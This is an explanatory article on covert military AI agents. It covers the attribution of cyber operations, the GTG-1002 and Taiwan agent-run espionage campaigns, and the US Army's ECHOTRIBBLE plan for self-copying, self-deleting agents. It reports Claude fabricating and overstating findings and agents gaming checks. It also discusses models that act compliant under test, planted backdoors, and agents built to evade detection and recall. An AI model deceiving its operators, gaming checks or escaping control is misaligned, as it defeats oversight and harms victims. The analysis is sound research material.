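# Covert military AI: agents that operate hidden in civilian and military environments

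## What covert military AI is and how operations are traced

Covert military AI is states' use of AI agents in operations they want to keep hidden or hard to trace. These operations take place in computer networks, in public debate and on the ground, often through civilian systems such as a company's servers, a social media platform or a lorry. States ran secret operations long before computers existed, and self-spreading programs have spread beyond their makers' control since 1988. With AI agents, software chooses the next step during an operation, which changes the evidence investigators use to trace the operation to a government.

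### Agents, operators and two kinds of secrecy

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, compares a chatbot that suggests the best time to visit Italy with an agent that also books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how agents work. A language model drafts a plan and selects a tool, the system runs the tool, and the model assesses the result before choosing the next step. The system may also keep a memory and fetch outside data. An agent can take dozens of actions in a row this way with no human input.

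The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent its task and runs it. In the Italian example, the operator is the traveller. One operator can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety each by Csernatoni and Pawlak's calculation.

American doctrine usefully distinguishes "covert" from "clandestine" operations, though everyday speech treats the words as interchangeable. The sponsor of a covert operation means to hide its own role, even if everyone sees the effects, while the sponsor of a clandestine operation wants nobody to notice the operation at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) gives the CIA's orchestration of the 1953 coup in Iran as an example of covert action.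 Anyone could see that a government had fallen, but the United States meant to hide its role. Recruiting a foreign informant is clandestine, because the informant loses most of his value once his own side knows about him.

The distinction between covert and clandestine activity matters legally in the United States, where covert action needs a written finding by the president and clandestine activity does not. An operation in a computer network can be either, and presumably can change from one to the other. An intruder who hides in a power company's network for months is conducting a clandestine operation, which becomes covert when it causes a blackout. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, thought it safest to assume that the American role in a covert action would eventually become known. On that view, secrecy mainly delays a sponsor's exposure.

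### From worms to agents

Programs that act on their own are not new. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, from a computer at MIT. Within hours it had infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to a history by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The worm copied itself and reinfected machines much faster than Morris had expected, severely slowing military and university systems. It destroyed no files, and Morris had no state backing.

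Stuxnet was a weapon, apparently built to disrupt Iran's enrichment of uranium. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, summarises the security company Symantec's analysis of the worm. Stuxnet recorded a time stamp and details of the machine at each infection. Researchers used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the worm attacked between June 2009 and May 2010. Its makers could not count on controlling it remotely, because their main target computers were unlikely to have an internet connection, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the program. The worm's means of spreading carried it far beyond the five organisations it targeted.

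NotPetya did much more damage. It struck critical infrastructure and government targets in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, then spread uncontrolled between corporate networks to dozens of unrelated companies, including the shipping line Maersk, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*. A Pennsylvania hospital group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts three victims' combined losses at nearly $1 billion, and the news site CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide.

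In all three cases the author had fixed the program's rules in advance. The results might surprise him, as they surprised Morris, but an analyst who took a copy apart could work out what it would do next. The analyst has much less to go on with an agent, because the operator supplies a goal and the model chooses each step based on what the last one found. Two runs against the same network may therefore take different routes. Some programs fall between these two types. APT28, an espionage group backed by the Russian government, used a data-mining tool called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets; according to Google, the tool sent queries to a language model through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

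Agents will not necessarily spread further than worms did. NotPetya ran in a Pennsylvania hospital just as it ran in a Ukrainian ministry, whereas an agent could in principle recognise a hospital and leave it alone. But nobody can count on this restraint. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that reinforcement learning, the training by reward that makes agents goal-directed, produces systems that pursue goals by whatever means work. They cite work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which agents with flexible tools exploited loopholes and gamed the checks on them. An agent may well try something its operator forgot to rule out. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2025) calls the general condition a "control deficit", meaning that the technology has reached operational use while technical robustness, operators' trust in it and the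 rules for its use all lag behind. The paper relies on structured expert judgement rather than measurement, but the three worms give it some support, since even programs with fixed rules escaped their creators' control.

### The four forms

Covert military AI takes four forms. Inside computer networks, agents break in and steal data, or keep access that they could later use to do damage. In public debate, AI-run personas (invented people with their own accounts) argue and spread claims on behalf of a sponsor. This is covert in the strict sense, because the sponsor is hidden but the posts are public. On the ground, autonomous machines such as drones wait in civilian vehicles or buildings and are clandestine until they move. In the fourth form, someone plants hidden behaviour in an AI model, which the adversary then installs on its own systems.

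Planted behaviour worries militaries because they increasingly rely on models trained by others, and because nobody can predict everything a model will do from its parameters. A sabotaged model might pass its acceptance tests and work well for years, then misjudge a target in circumstances that only the saboteur had foreseen. The closest parallel is a hypothetical hardware attack in Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, in which an adversary tampers with a computer before delivery so that it destroys itself on a set date, without ever having been online. With models, the weak point is testing, which armed forces rely on heavily to decide what to trust. Project Ploughshares warns of systems that appear compliant during tests and behave differently in use. Neither source reports an actual act of sabotage, and the behaviour Project Ploughshares describes can emerge without a saboteur.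 A victim would see only its own system going wrong, and would have to decide whether the cause was an attack, an accidental flaw or an operator's mistake before it could ask who was responsible.

### Attribution at three levels

Attribution means identifying the machines and people behind an operation and the state that directed them. Rid and Buchanan observe in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that human lives and the security of the state may depend on getting it right.

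Lin asks separately which machines an intrusion came from, who carried it out and who is ultimately responsible. He illustrates the distinction with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has hijacked it from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. The friend complained about a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but neither man mentioned hacking. One could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin concludes that choosing among them is a matter of policy and political judgement, made in light of the facts. The legal tests for responsibility are a separate subject.

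Investigators nearly always rely on a mixture of evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes how they examine the intruder's techniques and malware, then the infrastructure behind the attack, and combine these findings with analysis of the likely motive and with outside reports. The case of APT1, a group that spied on companies from 2006 to 2013, includes each of these kinds of evidence.

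The security company Mandiant matched server addresses, file names and pieces of code from one intrusion to the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China* reports that over two years Mandiant counted 1,905 logins to APT1's relay computers from 832 internet addresses, 98 per cent of which were Chinese.

The operators' habits helped reveal who they were. They used a simplified Chinese keyboard layout in 97 per cent of the remote sessions. They mostly logged in between 8am and 6pm local time, Monday to Friday, with a break of about two hours for lunch. Members of the group had registered web domains with email addresses that also appeared elsewhere online, often next to personal details. Mandiant (2013) published three personas pieced together from such details, though Lin notes that the company was far less sure of the real names.

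Technical traces were not enough for the last step, linking the hackers to a state, so Mandiant relied on circumstantial evidence. The victims' industries matched those that China had identified as strategic to its growth. Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had a mission and resources similar to the hackers', was based in the same part of Shanghai, and was recruiting English speakers with the right computing skills. Mandiant had high confidence in the match but acknowledged one other possibility, that a second, secret and well-funded organisation had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. Governments can sometimes fill such gaps with intelligence sources that a company lacks. Lin's hypothetical case includes an infiltrated hackers' forum. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, monitoring equipment that was already in place reportedly helped investigators identify North Korea.

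### What an agent hides and what it leaves behind

Much of the case against APT1 rested on when its members slept and ate lunch and what language they typed in. An agent can work round the clock in whatever language its operator prefers, and it has no typing rhythm, which Lin says can be enough to identify an individual. It may also write new code for each target, which would weaken the links investigators draw between intrusions. The loss of evidence is likely to be greatest at the middle level, the people. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that thousands of agents may act for one person without being outwardly distinguishable from human users, and that machine-generated false signals can mislead an investigation.

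Investigators can still use other evidence. An agent has to reach its target through some machine, so there are still servers and addresses to find. Investigators can still infer the operator's interests from the choice of victims, and an informant in the operator's office is as useful as before. Some operators will keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Those approvals will tend to fall within a working day, so working hours may again be useful as evidence.

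Agents also leave new kinds of traces. The operator writes instructions, known as prompts, often in plain language, and these may reveal an operation's purpose when a fragment of code would not. Logs may preserve each step the agent took. Records can also include private messages between agents, which leaked along with tens of thousands of email addresses when Moltbook's owners misconfigured a database. If the model runs on a company's servers, the operator needs an account there, and the company can monitor that account. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported state-linked misuse of their services.

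The value of these traces depends on the operator. An account in a false name, like Karen's computer, leads to the next link in the chain but doesn't prove who is at the end of it. An operator can also avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. A state with good engineers and its own hardware can do this. Provider records will therefore tend to expose operators who are careless or who want a more capable model than they can download. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for cryptographic agent identities and auditable action logs, but a government that wants to stay hidden has little reason to give its agents such identities.

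### Three questions for every case

Every operation of this sort raises the questions of how people noticed it, who could direct or stop it, and who was held responsible. The answers are unusually clear for the Morris worm. Students at Berkeley spotted it on the evening of its release, and so did Russell Brand, a Livermore computer scientist, when the load on his machine jumped a thousandfold within seconds. Morris could not call it back. He and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late, and others had to write a patch and disconnect machines. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and was sentenced to a fine, probation and community service.

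The third level of attribution, identifying the organization responsible, gets harder when a state is involved. In October 2020, more than three years after NotPetya, an American grand jury indicted six named officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment covers all three levels: the malware, the men accused of writing parts of it, and the unit they served in. It is only an accusation, and the law presumes the six innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

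## Two espionage campaigns run largely by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, discovered a spying campaign in which AI agents did most of the hacking. In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described another, against a government in Asia. People did more of this work in earlier operations. The members of APT1 typed their own commands, and American prosecutors accuse GRU officers of having written parts of NotPetya. Both of the newer campaigns were clandestine, since the operators wanted to take information unnoticed. Anthropic could observe the operators' accounts because the operators were using its model. Dream had only an archive of files that the agents had produced, and nobody has publicly established who deployed those agents.

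### GTG-1002 and the division of labour

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main account of the earlier campaign. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

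The operators worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands. They built a framework around it in which Claude split each campaign into small technical jobs and other instances of Claude carried them out. The framework recorded each attack's progress, so a campaign could stop and resume over several days. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group focused its own engineering on connecting these tools to Claude.

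Each campaign began when a person entered a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit those it found and prepared a report, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. People also had to approve the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and they made the final decision about which data to take. Anthropic roughly estimates that the agents worked for one to four hours, and the human operator for two to ten minutes, to get from the first scan to a foothold inside the network. To steal a database, it estimates that the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

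Humans were in the loop, but only occasionally. In the announcement accompanying its report, Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. If each of the 30 targets counted as one campaign and every campaign ran its full course, the operators would have made 120 to 180 such decisions. The real number was probably lower, because most of the attempts failed.

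Anthropic's best-known figure is that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, and it puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". It doesn't define the unit of effort, and the human share varies considerably with the unit. Measured by time, the operator's share of the two stages above was only about 3 to 5 per cent. But people made nearly all the decisions about whom to spy on, whether to break in and what to steal, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure is best read as a measure of labour rather than control.

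Anthropic first wrote that the agents had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". No human team could type that fast, but an ordinary scanning script could easily match the pace, so the speed proves only that the campaign was automated. The better evidence that a model was choosing the steps is that Anthropic ran the model and could examine its prompts and outputs.

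The agents were also unreliable. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which used up the time that the agents were supposed to save. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They would be especially troublesome in espionage, because an intelligence service may pass on a false report to people who cannot check it.

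Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. It attributes the discovery to how sustained the attack was, but does not say which signal it detected. Over the next ten days its staff traced the extent of the operation, closed accounts as they found them, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. They used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

Closing the accounts cut the operators off from the model, a kind of control nobody had over the Morris worm or NotPetya. But it could not undo what the operators had already done. Anthropic found signs that they had handed lasting access to some networks to other teams, who could have kept using it without Claude.

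### The case for blaming China

Anthropic states with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it has published little evidence for this. The company describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and lists the kinds of organisation the group attacked. Both points are consistent with sponsorship by China, but also by several other states. The report contains no internet addresses, account details, sample instructions or file fingerprints. This is a serious gap because other security teams cannot search their own records for the same intruder, and outside researchers cannot test the attribution.

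Anthropic names no unit or individual and discusses no alternative explanation. Mandiant published far more about APT1, including the army unit it suspected and the one other explanation it could not rule out.

The attribution may still be right. A company that hosts a model can normally see how a customer signed up and paid, where the connections came from, and the text and time of every instruction. With GTG-1002, the instructions would have included the list of targets, and the times of the approvals would probably have matched working hours in some time zone. Anthropic also dealt with government authorities, who may have had their own intelligence. And it had reason to withhold details, since publishing them would teach the next group what to avoid. But all of this is inference about what the company could have known, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

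Anthropic had conflicting interests in publishing the report. Admitting that spies had used Claude against real victims is embarrassing. But the company also sells Claude to defenders, and it argues in the report that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers make it crucial for cyber defence.

### The July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan

Dream's evidence was an online archive of about 160 megabytes, which the firm found while tracking hackers more generally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. The archive contained 1,395 files that the agents had generated as they worked. Dream published its findings on 12 August 2026 without naming the victim. The *Financial Times* identified it as Taiwan, citing a person with knowledge of the incident.

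The operator had built the system from two open-source frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. Such a framework supplies an agent's loop, memory and tools, and the user chooses which language model to connect to it. The Russian news outlet The Insider examined Dream's report. Its article, *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, describes agents labelled A to Q. Up to eight worked at once. One might guess passwords while another probed a data interface and a third studied the government's suppliers.

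The agents began with a single government portal. They used the code it sends to every visitor's browser to work out the layout of 21 connected government systems, including the single sign-on service that lets officials enter many systems with one login. Over four days the framework launched twelve waves of attacks and used the results of each to plan the next. It scored the possible routes by their chance of success and moved agents to the most promising ones. When a route failed, it sent an agent to search vulnerability databases and published research for another (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*). Separate agents rechecked each finding before the framework recorded it as confirmed.

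The agents found the official documentation for the sign-on service, downloaded two sample programs meant for government developers, and searched the code for flaws. According to The Insider, they identified several possible weaknesses, but none led to a confirmed break-in. They found the openings that worked through ordinary tests of running servers. Developers had left test pages exposed, a staff database required no login, and officials had passwords that anyone could derive from their employee numbers.

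Dream reports that the agents compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Nearly all the damage from the compromised accounts came from the sign-on service. Cardiet (2026) points out in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* that the passwords belonged to an office portal of little value, but 84 of the 85 accounts also gave access to an internal system. Cardiet works for Vectra AI, which sells intrusion detection tools.

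Reports differ on how much further the agents got. Lagonsin writes that they moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities. A scan is a search for a way in and doesn't show that the agents found one.

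The numbers may also be unreliable because, as Cardiet notes, they come from the framework's own reports, although Dream itself checked how often the stolen accounts gave access to the internal system. Claude had exaggerated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign, and the model behind the Taiwan intrusion may have done the same. Having other agents recheck the findings helps, but if they all ran on one model, they could share its mistakes. Cardiet adds that a Dream spokesperson told the trade publication CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of the entity's systems. That is hard to reconcile with 85 compromised accounts, unless the spokesperson meant that the victim had not confirmed the compromises.

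Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed part of Dream's account. It at first declined to comment, citing confidentiality, according to UDN's *疑似大陸駭客發動首樁AI自主網攻 入侵台灣政府網站*, a Taiwanese news report. On 13 August it announced that its monitoring units had detected an abnormal attack on government agencies in July. It said the attack showed clear signs of coming from overseas and that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. It also said that it had established the attack's source, methods and extent, and that the affected bodies had dealt with it, but it didn't say how many accounts or records were involved. There is therefore good evidence that an attack using AI agents affected some agencies, but the evidence for Dream's exact totals is weaker.

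It is unclear who noticed the attack first. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports both the ministry's claim that it detected the attack itself and the *Financial Times* account, which credits Dream. Dream found the archive in early July and alerted the affected government through national emergency response teams. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing warnings on 20 July, about two weeks after the four-day campaign, according to UDN's *境外駭客發動AI代理工具攻擊政府網站 數發部聯防應變*. The ministry may have detected the attack before the first warning, but it has given no date more exact than July.

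### From machines to people to a state

In the GTG-1002 case, investigators started with the accounts on Anthropic's service. Through them, Anthropic could see that one group of customers was targeting about 30 organisations at the same time. The victims could hardly have connected the intrusions themselves, because each saw only its own network, where the intruder was using tools that thousands of legitimate testers also use.

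Dream, by contrast, started with the agents' working files, a detailed record of what each agent tried during one campaign, how the framework ranked its options, and where it failed. Investigators of ordinary intrusions rarely get such a complete record. Yet they can learn a lot about the agents from an archive like this and almost nothing about the operator. The ministry referred to an overseas source, which suggests that it also had some evidence about the machines, but it did not disclose the evidence or name the country.

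The archive's main clue about the people involved was the language of the internal notes. They were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which government websites use in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Dream concluded that the operator worked in Chinese and very probably had a connection to China.

This clue is weaker than it would have been in APT1's time. People in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere also write Simplified Chinese. More importantly, an operator who wanted to throw suspicion on China could fill an archive with Chinese notes by giving an agent a single line of instruction. APT1's keyboard layout was persuasive because it matched several other kinds of evidence over years, and faking all of them together would have taken a lot of work.

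Planting a clue makes sense only if the operator expected somebody to find the files. Carelessness is the simpler explanation for an archive of 1,395 files left online, and a careless operator probably keeps notes in a language he reads. Even so, the notes show at most which language that is. He could be an intelligence officer, a contractor or a criminal who hopes to sell the records. Whether China would be responsible for his actions depends on the law of state responsibility.

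Neither Dream nor the ministry named a state, although Taiwan's government regularly accuses Beijing of "hybrid warfare". Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025. Officials may have lacked proof in this case, or may have had it and chosen not to disclose it. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

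Given Taiwan's situation, China would be the first suspect in any theft of Taiwanese officials' personnel records, even without the notes in Simplified Chinese. That background makes Chinese involvement likely, but it also makes it easy to treat a suspicion as a finding. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) stated as fact that China had launched the attack, which goes well beyond what Dream had concluded.

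### What a provider can see

The two cases suggest that using a hosted model leaves evidence that is valuable to investigators and held only by the provider. Anthropic could identify accounts, compare their activity across victims and shut them down while the campaign was still running. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 with 37 codes of the same kind as GTG-1002, so the company now tracks many such groups. Anthropic can see only activity on its own service, and it acknowledged that it could not see any work the GTG-1002 operators may have done with other models.

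Agents built on open-source frameworks may still depend on a company's model. Hermes and OpenClaw run on the operator's own machines, so their developers cannot see what the agents do, but a model provider might. Dream never identified the model used against Taiwan. If it was commercial, its provider may have records of the campaign without having recognised them, but investigators could not tell which company to ask. No such records exist if the operator ran an open-weight model on its own hardware. TechRadar's description of "eight open-source AI models" confuses the agents with the model behind them and makes it sound certain that the model was open-weight.

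Two later investigations show that other sources can take the provider's place. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group Vapor Panda used a framework called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders went on to work inside nine of those organisations' networks. ARTEX ran mostly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike still attributed the campaign to a group with links to China. It was already tracking Vapor Panda, although it had never seen the group use AI tools, and it recovered transcripts in which the operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

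Kaspersky, another security company, was more cautious in attributing a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. It found Chinese comments in the scripts, the use of a Chinese internet service, and a control server that mostly restarted during business hours. It concluded that the operators spoke Chinese but did not link them to any known group. The agents may have worked at any hour, but people still had to maintain the server, so the restarts provided evidence similar to what exposed APT1, though on a smaller scale.

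An investigator without access to a provider's records therefore depends on the operator's mistakes, knowledge of earlier campaigns, or experimental methods for tracing an agent to its owner. A new group that used an open-weight model and cleaned up its files would leave much less evidence. Such a group is also less likely to appear in a public report, so investigators probably succeed less often than the published cases suggest.

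### Which attack was the first autonomous one?

Writers have called both campaigns the first autonomous attack. Dotterer and colleagues, at the US Army Cyber Institute, call the September 2025 operation "the first documented autonomous cyber attack". Eleven months later, SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) called the Taiwan intrusion the first. Both claims can be right only if "autonomous" or "first" means something different in each.

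GTG-1002 was not fully autonomous. People chose every target, and the framework requested their approval before the most serious steps. Anthropic made the narrower claim that it was the first documented cyberattack that agents had carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

The Taiwan case comes closer to full autonomy than the GTG-1002 campaign. Dream reported that the agents changed tactics, looked for new weaknesses and checked their findings without human direction at each step, and no source describes approval points like those in GTG-1002. But Dream's report used the term "near-autonomous". Its chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, went further, telling the *Financial Times* that he had never seen such an end-to-end autonomous attack, and most headlines followed his description. Taiwan's ministry described a hybrid of manual hacking and help from agents. Cardiet also concludes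 that a person was in the loop. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the victim and set the objective.

By Thomas's standard, no weapon or program would ever be autonomous, since a person always starts it. A more useful test is how much the agents could do between one human decision and the next. In the GTG-1002 campaign, they could spend hours scanning a network and preparing a break-in before they had to wait for a person to decide. The agents used against Taiwan may have gone from one wave of attacks to the next without waiting, but the available accounts do not establish when the operator intervened. The Taiwan agents probably had more freedom than the GTG-1002 agents, but neither set of agents was independent of its operator.

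Calling the intrusion in Taiwan the "first" is also hard to defend, because GTG-1002 had already attacked government agencies in 2025. The security company Trend Micro describes another group that compromised six government entities in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, half a year before the intrusion in Taiwan. According to Trend Micro, an AI agent supported that group from the initial break-in to the movement through the networks. All these rankings also cover only attacks that somebody discovered and chose to publish, which is a particular weakness when the operations are clandestine.

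Dream has a commercial reason to prefer the more dramatic version. Shalev Hulio, Gil Dolev and former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz founded the firm in 2023. It employs about 350 people and works for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Becker, who previously ran cyber operations for the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, argued that every government must now take permanent compromise as its basic assumption, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. A government that accepted this advice would presumably want to buy more of what Dream sells. The ministry confirmed Dream's central finding, but the firm's commercial interest is a reason to rely on its description of what the agents did rather than on the superlatives.

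The agents used mostly familiar methods. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told TechRadar that they "invented nothing new" to carry out the intrusion. They also weren't especially fast. Cardiet compares the four days in Taiwan with a ransomware attack that a crew completed without AI in under 17 hours, and with an intrusion that took less than ten hours, in which a person set the objectives and agents carried them out. The targets and goals differed too much for a fair comparison of speed, but the times still give some reason to doubt that more autonomy always makes an intrusion faster.

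The change is more likely to be in the money, time and skilled staff an operation requires. Becker says that an operation against national infrastructure used to require a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work, whereas every component of this one was publicly available. Dream has not published what the operation cost or how many people prepared it, so the size of any reduction is unknown, but a reduction is plausible. Agents can do the tedious work of trying every possible way into 21 government systems. Old weaknesses that survived because no skilled attacker had time to look for them become more dangerous when agents can do the searching. In November 2026 Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator who had used twelve agents against organisations in 11 countries, with Taiwan's emergency services among the targets.

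## ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's plan for self-copying cyber agents

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army programme to develop AI agents that would find their own way through an adversary's computer network, copy themselves onto other devices there and disable a target. Its official name is the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which leads the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, would use the tool. Nobody has shown that the agents exist, but their requirements are written down, whereas investigators of the GTG-1002 and Taiwan intrusions had to infer the operators' aims from the agents' activity.

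The programme drew little notice until 19 October 2026, when the news site The Intercept published Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), based on documents the Army had circulated to potential contractors. A day later, Stanciuc's *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026) showed that much of the plan was also on a public website.

### The public records

The website belongs to the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, that connects the Army with technology companies. CFIC runs the project with ArCTIC, the Army's cyber technology centre. According to the event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work both in the cloud and in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. A summary of an event for companies describes software that would move through infrastructure on its own,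 "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets".

In an example from that event's slides, someone loads the software onto a laptop. The software then searches the local network for more machines and builds a separate version of itself for each type, in this case a Windows 11 PC, a desktop Mac and an iPad. Any office might own these devices, so the example reveals little about whose network the Army has in mind.

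The event took place in Augusta on 24 June 2026. Stanciuc counts 43 attendees from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and an Air Force cyber squadron. A call for white papers from companies appeared on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website, on 16 July, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. Companies submitted 65. Five presented their proposals at an online event from 6 to 8 October, and on the last day the assessors chose one bid. CFIC has not named the winner. A statement of work and a contract were to follow.

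The slides schedule a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, because the assessors chose a bid less than seven weeks before it. If the company needed the full six months from October, it would deliver in April 2027.

*Agenți AI care intră singuri în rețele* (2026), a Romanian article published by Ziua News on 24 October, still gave 23 November as the target date. That date has now passed, apparently without any public report of a prototype or even a signed contract. But the Army would be unlikely to announce the delivery of a secret weapon, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the project has stalled.

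The idea is plausible. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly accessible AI models can power a worm that adapts its behaviour as it spreads, according to SOFX's *Researchers Identify New AI-Enabled Malware That Tailors Its Attack to Every Device* (2026). However, *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, identifies elite exploit development, the skilled work of turning software flaws into ways to break into systems, as the main technical bottleneck for destructive worms. States have carried out the recent major worm attacks, and the US Army can presumably find such skills more easily than a lone hacker can.

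### What only The Intercept has seen

The public wording about neutralising "threats" could describe a tool for attacking others or for hunting intruders on the Army's own systems. In leaked answers to contractors' questions, however, the Army describes ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, Biddle reports. Neutralising a target could include disabling it permanently or temporarily, or "deleting the threat from the target". The last phrase fits removing malware at least as well as an attack, so the Army may also have some defensive use in mind.

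To stay hidden, the agents should report back to the Army as little as possible, conceal any transmissions they have to make, and destroy themselves when they have finished, ideally before the victim notices them, according to the same leak. Operators would give them initial triggers that set what and where to attack. *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, from Tom's Hardware, mentions a further requirement, "Self-Directed Behavior".

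Stanciuc notes that her publication has not seen the documents. But one that Biddle quotes contains the same phrase about "threats/targets" as CFIC's public summary, which is some reason to trust the documents. ARCYBER did not respond to Biddle's questions.

### What the Army would give up

An operator can stay in control of an agent only if they know what it is doing, can stop it, and can find out afterwards what it did. ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements would make all three harder.

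If the agents move without human direction, the Army will know where it released them and what it told them to look for, but not the route they took. GTG-1002's agents waited for a person's approval before breaking in, whereas an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have to decide for itself whether the next machine belonged to the adversary. If it decided wrongly, the Army might never learn whose computers it had entered.

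Copying makes recall harder because a stop order would have to reach every copy, including those on devices that had since been switched off or moved to another building. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI Worm* (2026) quotes a research paper on a worm so decentralised that taking one point of control offline would not stop it. The Army would also have to test the version for each type of device, since a successful test on a Windows PC would not guarantee that the iPad version behaved the same way.

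Infrequent reports make military sense because every transmission gives the defender something to detect. But a commander who hears nothing cannot tell whether an agent is waiting, has broken down or is working in the wrong network. A stop order also cannot reach an agent in an air-gapped system. Stuxnet's makers faced the same limit, but they had at least fixed the program's rules in advance.

An agent cut off from the internet also cannot use a model on a remote server. It would have to bring a model with it or find one inside the target network. Closing an account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, would then not stop it.

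Self-deletion could help the Army keep control, because an agent that reliably erased itself after a mission could not keep spreading as an ordinary worm can. But in the published accounts, an agent deletes itself once its mission is complete. An agent that never finds its target would never reach that point, and its copies might not either.

Deletion would also destroy evidence. Investigators of both Stuxnet and the Taiwan campaign depended on records the software left behind. If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent left no files and had sent few reports, the best record of its actions might be in the victim's logs. If a government then accused the United States of shutting down a hospital, the Army itself might be unable to tell whether the accusation was true.

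Under "minimal human oversight", people make most of their decisions at the beginning, when they set the triggers. This is a form of control, since a narrow trigger could confine an agent to one type of machine or one network. But a trigger works only as well as its writer can foresee what the agent will meet. American rules on secret operations determine who would have to approve an agent's release.

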